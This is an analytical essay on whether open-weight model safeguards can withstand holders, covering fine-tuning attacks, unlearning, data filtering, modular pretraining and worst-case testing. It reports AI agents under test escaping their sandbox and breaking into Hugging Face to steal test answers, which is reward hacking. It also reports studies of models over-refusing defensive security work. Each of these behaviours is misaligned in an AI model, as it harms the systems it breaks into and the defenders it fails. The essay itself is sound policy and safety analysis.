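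In the 1980s, some software companies sold their programs with a dongle, a small device the program checked for before running. Others marked part of the hard disk as faulty and hid essential code there, where ordinary copying would miss it. Customers could defeat most of these schemes by going through the program with a debugger, a tool for examining running code, and deleting every instruction that called the copy protection. Hobbyists did this for sport and raced to publish the results. Even people who had paid for a program often preferred the unprotected version, because it was easier to back up and often more reliable.

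A model's refusals are like a program's copy protection: the model works without them, and some users would rather not have them. Fine-tuning can remove refusals without anyone locating them, even though they are not separate instructions that a holder can delete.

Software companies reliably prevented copying only when they kept essential parts of the program away from the customer, whether in the dongle itself, on a licence server or, later, in the cloud. In 2008, Anderson suggested that selling software as an online service might be the ultimate copy protection, and *Copyright and DRM* records that the industry later did so. Developers of closed AI models use the same arrangement.

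Vendors who still sold copies had another advantage, because users needed their security fixes for protection against outside attackers. Microsoft began issuing regular security updates in 2003, and a business that ran unlicensed software risked going without them. A misuser who runs a model on a disconnected machine doesn't need any fixes.

### Pay television

Anderson used German students who wanted to watch Star Trek as an example of determined attackers. Broadcasters' efforts to keep such people out show how much a company can do against attackers who hold the equipment but still depend on its service.

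Anyone under a satellite's beam can receive its signal, so broadcasters scrambled the picture and gave each subscriber a smartcard containing a master key. They also broadcast control messages along with the picture. The card used its key to turn these messages into a short code that the set-top box needed to unscramble the picture. The code changed about every half-second. When a subscriber stopped paying, the broadcaster could send a message that disabled the card.

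But the card was in the adversary's home. Pirates took the cards apart, extracted their secrets and sold clones within months of each new design. By the middle of 1995, Sky TV was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. Anderson and Kuhn warned in *Tamper Resistance* against trusting such hardware because attackers routinely broke smartcards.

Broadcasters could issue new cards, but each one cost several dollars, so they did not want to issue them more than once a year. In the meantime, they bought pirate cards and looked for any small difference from the real ones. They could then broadcast a program for the cards to run that produced the right code on genuine cards and a wrong one on clones.

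Eurocrypt, another pay-TV system, had an efficient way to cancel a stolen key. Its designers arranged the subscribers' keys in a tree, and the subscribers on each branch shared a group key. To cut off one card, the broadcaster sent a new master key to every branch that did not contain that card. Ten million subscribers can be divided in half only about 23 times, so fewer than fifty messages were enough to reach everyone else. The industry later made its cards much harder to forge and took the main commercial pirates to court.

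All these technical measures against pay-TV piracy worked because viewers wanted to watch the next programme. The broadcaster could make a cloned card useless by changing something it depended on, but nobody could take back a film that a viewer had already unscrambled and recorded. Downloaded weights are like that recording. They run offline without any help from the developer, so the developer cannot disable them.

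Broadcasters could also tolerate partial failure. Sky stayed in business while pirates took 5% of its revenue, and some software companies even benefited when people tried a pirated program and later bought it. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, safeguards that failed one time in twenty would be much harder to accept.

Computer makers tried to give ordinary PCs a similar lock. In 2002, Anderson described a plan by Intel and others for a chip that would check what software a PC was running. Disney could then send the PC an encrypted film, and the chip would release the key only while the machine remained in an approved state. According to *Copyright and DRM*, the attempt failed for business and technical reasons, although it led to security features that chipmakers still use. A developer might use such features to distribute weights that run only under approved conditions, but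 these would not be open weights in the usual sense, because holders could not modify them freely.

### Whether a developer could scramble the weights

Without special hardware, a developer might try to rewrite the model so that holders could run it but learn nothing from the file that would help them alter it. Cryptographers call this obfuscation. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and colleagues set a strict standard for it, under which having the obfuscated program should reveal no more than being able to send it inputs and see its outputs. They proved that no method can meet this standard for every program.

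Two simple programs illustrate the proof. Program C outputs a secret number β if its input is another secret number, α, and outputs zero otherwise. Someone who can only try inputs will almost never hit on α, so C looks like a program that always outputs zero. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the answer is β. Someone who has a copy of C, however thoroughly scrambled, can give it to D and see the answer 1. The scrambled copy therefore lets its holder learn something that a person who can only send inputs to C could not, because that person has no copy to give to D. The full proof combines C and D into a single program.

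The theorem by Barak and colleagues rules out a perfect scrambling method that would work on every program, so a developer who claims to have protected a model's weights needs evidence about that model and that method. Some programs may still be possible to protect. The programs in the proof are artificial, and a language model may be nothing like them. Cryptographers have since found ways to meet a weaker standard, under which nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and behaviour. Those methods are far too slow for a large language model, but they show that useful obfuscation is possible in principle.

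Even perfect obfuscation would not solve the whole problem. A misuser could still send the obfuscated model unlimited requests, with nobody monitoring them and no account to ban, and any jailbreak would keep working. Obfuscation would also prevent honest holders from fine-tuning the model by adjusting its weights.

### Closed models fail too

Gomes objects that fine-tuning also threatens closed models. Qi and colleagues attacked both the open-weight Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Gomes concludes that restricting downloads addresses only one way to get a model without safeguards.

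He is right that a closed model can be as easy to corrupt as an open one if its developer sells fine-tuning carelessly. But the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could have inspected the training examples, tested the result, monitored the customer's use of it, or deleted it. Meta did not have these powers with Llama 2. The experiment is good evidence that a developer who has them may fail to use them.

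The same applies to jailbreaks, which work on closed models too, sometimes for a long time.

Theft is a stronger objection, because it ends the developer's control. The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, points out that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, and that one person with access and bad intentions could leak it. The thief would then have a copy the developer can't change, just like someone misusing an open-weight model, and it might be a more capable model that was never prepared for release. A closed model has this advantage only until its weights are stolen.

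Gomes also argues that restrictions without good alternatives push people towards suppliers and systems that nobody supervises. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. The smuggling suggests that governments would find it even harder to restrict a file that people can copy for free. The survey is less relevant, since most of those employees presumably wanted to get their work done. Neither example shows what a would-be misuser does when no sufficiently capable model is available to download.

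Gomes proposes chips that record training runs and limit the computing power available to anyone who has not proved what they are running. This would restore some control over running copies, which is the right problem to address, but he also observes that removing safeguards takes hardly any computing power. A limit low enough to stop it would also stop a great deal of ordinary work. Misusers could also turn to older chips without the feature, and Gomes acknowledges that existing hardware is a difficulty.

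### Honest holders

Most people who download a model don't want to hurt anyone, but they can still weaken its safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can have this effect. An honest holder will usually want to know about such damage and repair it. For these people, much of the original argument for openness still holds, provided that someone publishes corrections and they install them.

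Responsible use by other holders of the weights does not protect a misuser's victims. A company that patches its own web server is safer even if other companies are careless. But however many hospitals maintain their models well, a fraudster's copy is just as dangerous to the people the fraudster targets.

The size of the honest majority is a poor guide to how many misusers there are. gpt-oss-120b has 3 million downloads a month, so if a made-up share of one in every 100,000 went to misusers, that would be 30 downloads a month, though downloads are not the same as people. Whether 30 misusers matter depends on what the model can help them do. For many models, the benefits to everyone else could easily be worth the risk. That is a reasonable argument for releasing them, but people who make it are accepting the harm and have not identified a defender who can prevent it.

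### Accidents inside laboratories

antirez thinks open-weight models are the mildest of the serious AI risks. He expects the first grave incident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff are testing a new model or when someone with access makes a mistake. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested by their developer, and he treats that episode as a pattern for worse ones. Open-weight models, he adds, come out only after testing, and after people have already used similarly capable models through paid services.

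This is a plausible forecast of where new dangers will appear first. A laboratory has its most capable models before anyone else does, and may give them tools and permissions that few outsiders could. Developers and governments can also use the delay before comparable open weights appear to learn from how people misuse the closed models. In the frozen-copy calculation, though, testing before release only sets the starting rate, K/t₀, and gives nobody a way to respond to what they discover later.

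A laboratory accident also leaves someone in charge of the machines. If the staff notice in time, they can shut the model down, take away its tools or fix the test environment. They may well fail, so antirez wants common rules and an international safety organisation to oversee them. But those rules would apply to a developer that can still intervene. An ability that alarmed a laboratory's staff may appear in weights that anyone can download in less than a year. After that, shutting down the laboratory's machines no longer stops other people from using the ability.

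## Safeguards meant to withstand the person who holds the weights

The developer of an open-weight model can act as a defender until it publishes the weights. Before then, it controls what goes into them and can decide not to release them. Refusal training gives little protection by itself because anyone who holds the weights can undo it cheaply. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

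These altered models are easy to find. An "abliterated" model is one that someone has changed so that it stops refusing requests, harmless or harmful. CBS News reported in October 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under that word. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. The count is only a rough measure of supply, because one original model can have many entries and some uploaders use other words. It also doesn't measure how many people use these models to cause harm. Some users have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, as Hugging Face's own staff did when they investigated the July attack.

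Someone misusing a model may not need an altered copy. Mindgard interfered with the written instructions that tell Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 how to behave, and got the model to explain how to make weapons. Anyone who runs a private copy writes those instructions themselves. The test is better evidence that the model's refusals failed than that its answers would have worked, because dangerous-looking output can be wrong and Mindgard sells protection for AI systems. Mindgard told Moonshot about the problem and had received no reply when CBS News published its article.

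### Training against tampering

A developer can try to make refusals harder to remove by simulating attacks during training. It tampers with the model as an attacker might, checks whether the harmful behaviour returns, and adjusts the weights so that the same tampering works less well. It then repeats the process with new attacks.

In latent adversarial training, for example, the simulated attacker alters the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next as it processes a request. The attacker chooses changes that push the model towards a harmful answer, and the developer trains the model to give a safe one anyway. Other methods simulate fine-tuning itself.

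None of these methods has held up well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier tests and found that attackers could consistently undo the existing defences within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. A step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. The researchers left TAR, a well-known method, out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate. Others had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

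The developer is at a disadvantage because it has to choose which attacks to simulate before the holder chooses a real one. Each simulation uses computing time, so the developer can run only a limited number of them, for a limited number of steps. The holder can keep going until the real attack works.

The dangerous knowledge also stays in the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote research by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over them. If a safeguard is a wrapper, an attacker can remove it without having to teach the model anything.

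### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. The developer collects text about a dangerous subject and trains the finished model to do badly on it, while also training on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about which word comes next in the dangerous text.

Circuit breaking instead targets the model's activations. The developer records the activations that dangerous text produces, then trains the model to replace them with an unrelated pattern that later layers cannot use. The training also keeps the activations for harmless text close to what they were.

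A model can appear to lack knowledge after unlearning but still retain it. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. A hundred examples could hardly teach a model virology from scratch, so unlearning had probably made the knowledge hard to access without erasing it.

Honest holders can disable a model's safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, and the protection quickly stopped working.

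### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A holder who then removes the model's refusals gets little dangerous knowledge from it. Filtering resembles the one form of copy protection that worked reliably, which was to keep an essential part of the product away from the customer.

*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of this idea on open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model processed 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the last 50 billion in a final phase with more scientific and instructional text.

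To build the filter, the researchers had another language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. They flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase.

The strong filter removed every flagged document. The weak filter did the same in the main phase of training, but in the final phase it sent flagged documents to a small program trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology. That program cleared almost half of them, so the weak filter removed only 4.96% of the final phase's documents. This two-stage filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

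The researchers could not responsibly test the models on real weapons work, so they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Each question has four options, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

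The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking suppressed correct answers slightly more than filtering did.

The filtered models' advantage appeared when the researchers attacked them by fine-tuning on the same 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps, or some 300 million tokens. They still showed substantial resistance, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not restore the filtered models' missing biology knowledge either.

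Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, and high-school and college biology. But the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of these tests because those subjects overlap too much with the threat questions. A virologist would presumably find the filtered model less useful, because filtering removes knowledge that both vaccine researchers and weapon-makers want.

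### How much resistance is enough

The full attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, that comes to about $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

The researchers expect the training material to be the harder part. Building the WMDP tests and documents cost more than $200,000, even though they are only harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. Someone who wanted to restore the real knowledge would have to collect and check far more sensitive text, and might already need to be an expert. That would stop many would-be misusers, but it would be a weaker obstacle to a government laboratory, and one successful group could share its restored model with everyone else. The researchers say nobody yet understands well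 how the effort of assembling such material relates to the results of training on it.

They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the final phase of training, hoping the model would learn the wrong facts. This did not clearly help, and in many cases the filtered models' scores on the threat questions rose. The researchers suspect that even false text familiarised the models with the subject, which helped them guess.

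These were also small models with modest abilities. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions, and did not train any of the models to follow instructions or use tools. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from related science that the filter left in.

Several leading developers had said by then that they filtered dangerous material from their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company's filter comes close to the one in the experiment.

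### Supplying the missing information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking was a much better safeguard in this test because it disrupts the way a model processes dangerous text, wherever the text comes from.

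| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on threat-related text | Resists about 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner | Resists, perhaps slightly better than filtering alone |
| Supplying a passage that contains the answer | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A misuser can combine the attacks in the last row, and none of the defences that the researchers tested survived the combination.

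This weakness may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the right passage could read it without the model. They also designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them given the abstract. The result therefore shows that a filtered model can find a fact on a page, but not that it could turn fifty difficult papers into a working method, which would be far more useful to a misuser. A stronger model with a search tool might manage that, and then the filter would help only when the misuser could not find the information.

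The same behaviour can be useful in a closed model, because a provider could train a filtered model and connect it to a restricted library only for trusted customers.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works better against some kinds of harm than others. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small share of its training documents. A model needs no rare facts to insult someone or go along with a harmful request, so it can still do both after the worst examples are removed.

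Knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus fits that description fairly well. Most of it comes from a specialised literature, and even a crude filter flagged less than a tenth of the training documents. A developer can remove those documents and still sell a model that writes letters, summarises contracts and repairs software.

Cyberattacks depend much more on skills that customers pay for. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to follow what the code does with input the programmer did not expect, and it has to do the same to help fix bugs. Mozilla used its list of Firefox flaws to repair them, but an attacker would have wanted the same list. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because strong coding ability is very valuable but also helps with attacks.

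A developer could filter out articles about particular attacks and keep the ordinary code. That might hinder a beginner who wants a ready-made technique. But the model would still understand programs, and a misuser could give it a published description of a flaw to work from. Removing the underlying skill would probably mean making the model bad at programming. O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology, so this comparison is based on how the two skills work, not on a direct experiment.

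### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable module

Filtering also creates a commercial problem. A developer that wants to sell a full version to vetted laboratories and publish a restricted version for everyone else has to train two models, which is extremely expensive at the largest sizes.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get both versions from one training run. The researchers, most of them at the software company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, call it gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. A language model consists of many layers, each of which contains a large block of weights that transforms the activations it receives. GRAM adds several small blocks, or modules, beside the large one, with one module for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the output for an input x is

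core(x) + m₁A₁(x) + m₂A₂(x) + m₃A₃(x) + m₄A₄(x)

Here A₁ to A₄ are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is present and 0 if it is not.

During training, the subject of each batch of text determines which weights change. When the batch is about virology, the general weights and the virology module both help to predict the next word, but training always updates the module and updates the general weights only some of the time. When the batch is ordinary text, training always updates the general weights, and the researchers sometimes switch on a module at random so that the general weights work well with or without it. Virology knowledge therefore builds up mostly in the virology module, which the developer can remove after training.

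Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while a module learns. This is a simplification, because in the main experiment on real text, the general weights also learned from about half of the sensitive batches.

That experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised private code. A developer can keep or remove each module separately, so one training run produces 16 possible versions.

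The researchers used a compute ratio to measure how much knowledge of a removed subject was left. They counted the training steps an ordinary model needed to predict the subject's text as well as the stripped model does, then divided that number by the ordinary model's total training steps. In an early experiment with children's stories sorted by topic, the GRAM model scored 0.61 on one removed topic, and a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65. Both models could predict much of each story because they had learned how stories and sentences usually go, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that 61% of the knowledge survived.

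On real text, removing a module worked about as well as filtering. GRAM did clearly better when the researchers left half of the training data unlabelled. The filtered models learned from the unlabelled sensitive documents and scored 0.85 on the subjects they were meant to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. This could matter a lot in practice, because no developer can label billions of documents perfectly.

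A developer of open weights would have to delete the module from the file before publishing it, because a holder could switch a disabled module back on.

The evidence that GRAM resists tampering is much thinner than the evidence in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues attacked their stripped models with about half a million tokens of text on each removed subject, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt mostly failed. The researchers describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect a larger attack to partly restore the knowledge, even in filtered models.

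They also trained models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters, and found that removal worked better in the larger ones. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened in the same way, which is encouraging for filtering too. Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with size, but this is harder to interpret because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew, so the larger models faced a relatively weaker attack.

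The researchers took their cybersecurity text from academic papers and kept ordinary code in the core. The stripped model predicted such papers less well, but they did not test whether it could still find flaws in software. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no way to separate a dangerous ability from a useful one if the two overlap too much.

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei mentioned this research as one method that might make open models safer. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it may never do so. Nobody yet knows how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

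### Testing the model as a hostile holder would

A developer that doubts its safeguards can measure how dangerous the model would be without them by training its own copy to be as harmful as possible. It then uses the result to decide whether to publish the model.

OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web, so the test also covered a misuser who looks up missing information. For cyberattacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text.

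OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. One is whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks, the level at which OpenAI's internal rules call for stronger safeguards. The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High either, even after fine-tuning with what the company considers the best training tools in the field.

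OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, and said that the results contributed to the decision to release it.

This test is a sounder basis for releasing weights than measuring how often the model refuses, because it assumes that the refusals will disappear. OpenAI also had better tools and more computing power than most misusers. But the test measures only what one team could achieve before a particular date. People will keep finding better ways to fine-tune and use the same weights, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights if a later method succeeds.

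The comparison with other open models is weaker evidence than the fixed threshold. It is reasonable for a single release, since a misuser gains little from a second model that is no better than the first. But if every developer relies on it, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass. After ten such releases, the total increase in danger could be large even though no single developer added much.

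Worst-case testing also cannot make a dangerous model safe to publish. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. Those safeguards included real-time monitoring, which a developer cannot do once the weights are public. If a developer could not rule out the same risk in an open-weight model, it would have to remove the ability before release or keep the weights private.

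A cautious decision by one developer does not bind the others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. One company can therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The paper's example is Meta, which released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Mandatory testing of the kind Amodei wants would close this gap only in countries that adopted it.

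### What hosting platforms can remove

Once the developer has published the weights, a hosting platform can still make dangerous versions harder to find. Hugging Face does remove files, at least when they contain malicious software. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (May 2026) reported that attackers had copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model and attached a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Before Hugging Face disabled it, the fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated that figure.

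The security company HiddenLayer found six more pages that used a similar program. One was named as an "uncensored" model, so people looking for a model without safeguards can become victims themselves.

TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes another case, in which the security company JFrog found at least 3,501 pages on Hugging Face that led visitors to malicious software. Hugging Face disabled them after JFrog reported the campaign. The researchers think the attackers expected each batch of pages to last only a couple of days and had the next one ready.

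Malicious software harms the people who download it, so they and the companies that protect them have good reason to report it to the platform hosting it. Someone who downloads an abliterated model usually gets what they wanted and has no reason to complain, and the people it could be used to harm may never learn that the file exists.

The platform also has to judge what each model is for. A security team and a criminal might download the same abliterated model, and its description may not make clear which of them it is meant for. Removing every such model would take a tool away from honest users, while people determined to misuse one could make their own version from the original weights.

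A platform can also restrict who downloads a file. Hugging Face hosts the threat-related documents that O'Brien and colleagues used, but researchers have to apply for access. The same arrangement could slow the spread of a dangerous model and give the platform a record of who asked for it. But the model would no longer be open-weight in the ordinary sense, and any approved user could still pass the file on.

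## People and organisations outside the model as the defenders

The people a misuser might attack don't have to wait for a developer or a hosting platform to act. A hospital can guard its network, a volunteer can repair the software the hospital runs, and a health agency can watch for outbreaks, all without any control over the misuser's copy of a model. The July 2026 letter relied on such third-party defenders when it argued that people who guard networks need AI comparable to the attackers'. This is the strongest security argument for open weights, because these defences can work even if nobody repairs a downloaded model.

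It also asks something different of openness. Flaws in the model no longer need fixing, and a model that refuses nothing may even suit a defender better. But the model has to help defence more than it helps attack. Let B be the harm that defenders prevent with the model and could not have prevented without it, and let A be the harm that attackers cause with it and could not have caused otherwise. Releasing the weights makes people safer only if

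B > A

Two sides can get very different amounts of use from the same file, so equal access does not show that B is larger.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of what followed. The models inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the tasks and tried to steal them. They escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetches software packages, then took over a machine that a customer of another company had left exposed. From there they attacked the system that processes datasets uploaded to Hugging Face. One weakness let them read passwords and other secrets, and another let them run their own commands.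 They then moved into Hugging Face's internal network.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys.

Hugging Face began its analysis with closed models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the work required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

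The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June, less than a month before the attack. The team used GLM-5.2 to analyse the records and decipher most of the attacker's encrypted code. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The only customer content the intruder had opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test.

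GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's staff understand the attack, a narrower role than some accounts suggest. The company ended the intrusion by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials. These are ordinary repairs, but staff could make them with more confidence once they knew what the intruder had touched.

### What a defender gains from owning a copy

Other defenders have met the same refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested language models on 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students protect networks. The models refused requests containing words associated with attacks 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. The models refused more often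 when students said they had permission to do the work.

The finding about permission comes from student competitions, which differ from professional work, but the problem is general. An attacker can also claim to have permission, so a provider has to check who its customers are in some other way. Anthropic now does this through a programme for vetted users, and says the lowest tier covers incident response and malware analysis. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a similar programme after the attack. Developers of closed models can therefore reduce wrongful refusals without publishing any weights.

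Models hosted by another company can't offer the same privacy as a model that defenders run themselves. The records of a break-in may contain working passwords and customers' personal details, and sending them to another company adds one more place they could leak from. The security company PromptArmor pointed out that Anthropic's programme did not cover Fable 5, and that customers could use that model only if they let Anthropic log their requests and have its staff review them. When Hugging Face ran its analysis with GLM-5.2, the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed on Hugging Face's own machines.

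Nobody can withdraw a copy of an open-weight model that someone already holds. This is dangerous when the holder is a misuser, but it also protects security teams from suddenly losing their tools. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed a protest letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief.

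Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and cited two security evaluations in which it performed about as well as leading American models. The saving is less useful to a small clinic without suitable computers or staff to run them. If the clinic pays another company to host the model, it also loses some of the privacy of running it on its own computers.

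Owners can also adapt a model to the job. Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders, told an audience in Helsinki that the team had tried several models before choosing an open one that it could adjust for security research and quickly train further. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that he also acknowledged that the same properties can help attackers.

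### Whether equal access gives equal benefit

In an August interview printed in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded from the incident that open models "remove the asymmetry of power and capabilities" between attackers and defenders, and that the world is usually safer when the two are more evenly matched. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that attackers already use AI agents not bound by any guardrails, and that open source is the fastest way to give everyone else the same capabilities.

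The company was more cautious in its own disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That advice follows directly from what happened. Delangue's conclusion needs further argument, because it concerns what everyone, including attackers, should be able to download.

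Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, says Delangue's claims for open models in defence are overstated. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports his reason, which is that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. SaferAI had tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The model refused none of the tasks, so it would comply with an intruder's requests as readily as it did with Hugging Face's. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

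A made-up example shows how a tool that speeds up both sides can still favour the attacker. A software company publishes a fix. An attacker needs 20 days of technical work to identify the flaw from the fix and write an attack. A hospital needs 30 days to install the fix, with four days spent on technical work and 26 spent waiting for approval and for a time when it can switch the machines off. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If both sides use a model that halves their technical work, the attacker needs 10 days and the hospital needs 28, so the hospital is exposed for 18.

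Hugging Face was in a much better position than Papadatos's hospital. Its main delay came from reading thousands of log entries, which a model can do far faster, and it had the staff and computers to run one. Delangue's argument is convincing for organisations like his. The hospital might still benefit indirectly if its software suppliers use AI to find flaws before attackers do, as Mozilla did with Firefox. But Mozilla used closed models, so this benefit does not depend on general release.

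The balance also depends on what a model does well. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched the technical depth of leading models on short, well-defined tasks but solved none of the challenges in a test of long attacks, where each step depends on earlier ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on that test. Much log analysis consists of short tasks, so a model with these strengths may help an investigator more than it helps someone who wants it to carry out a whole break-in. But a skilled attacker could still plan the attack and use the model for individual steps. The weakness also may not last, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open models only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking.

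Delangue's company depends on open models. The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents* reports that he followed the disclosure with a march in San Francisco and meetings with lawmakers. The incident was real regardless of his commercial interest, but it is a single case, and the attack was aimed at obtaining test answers and did little damage.

### Attack tools that both sides already share

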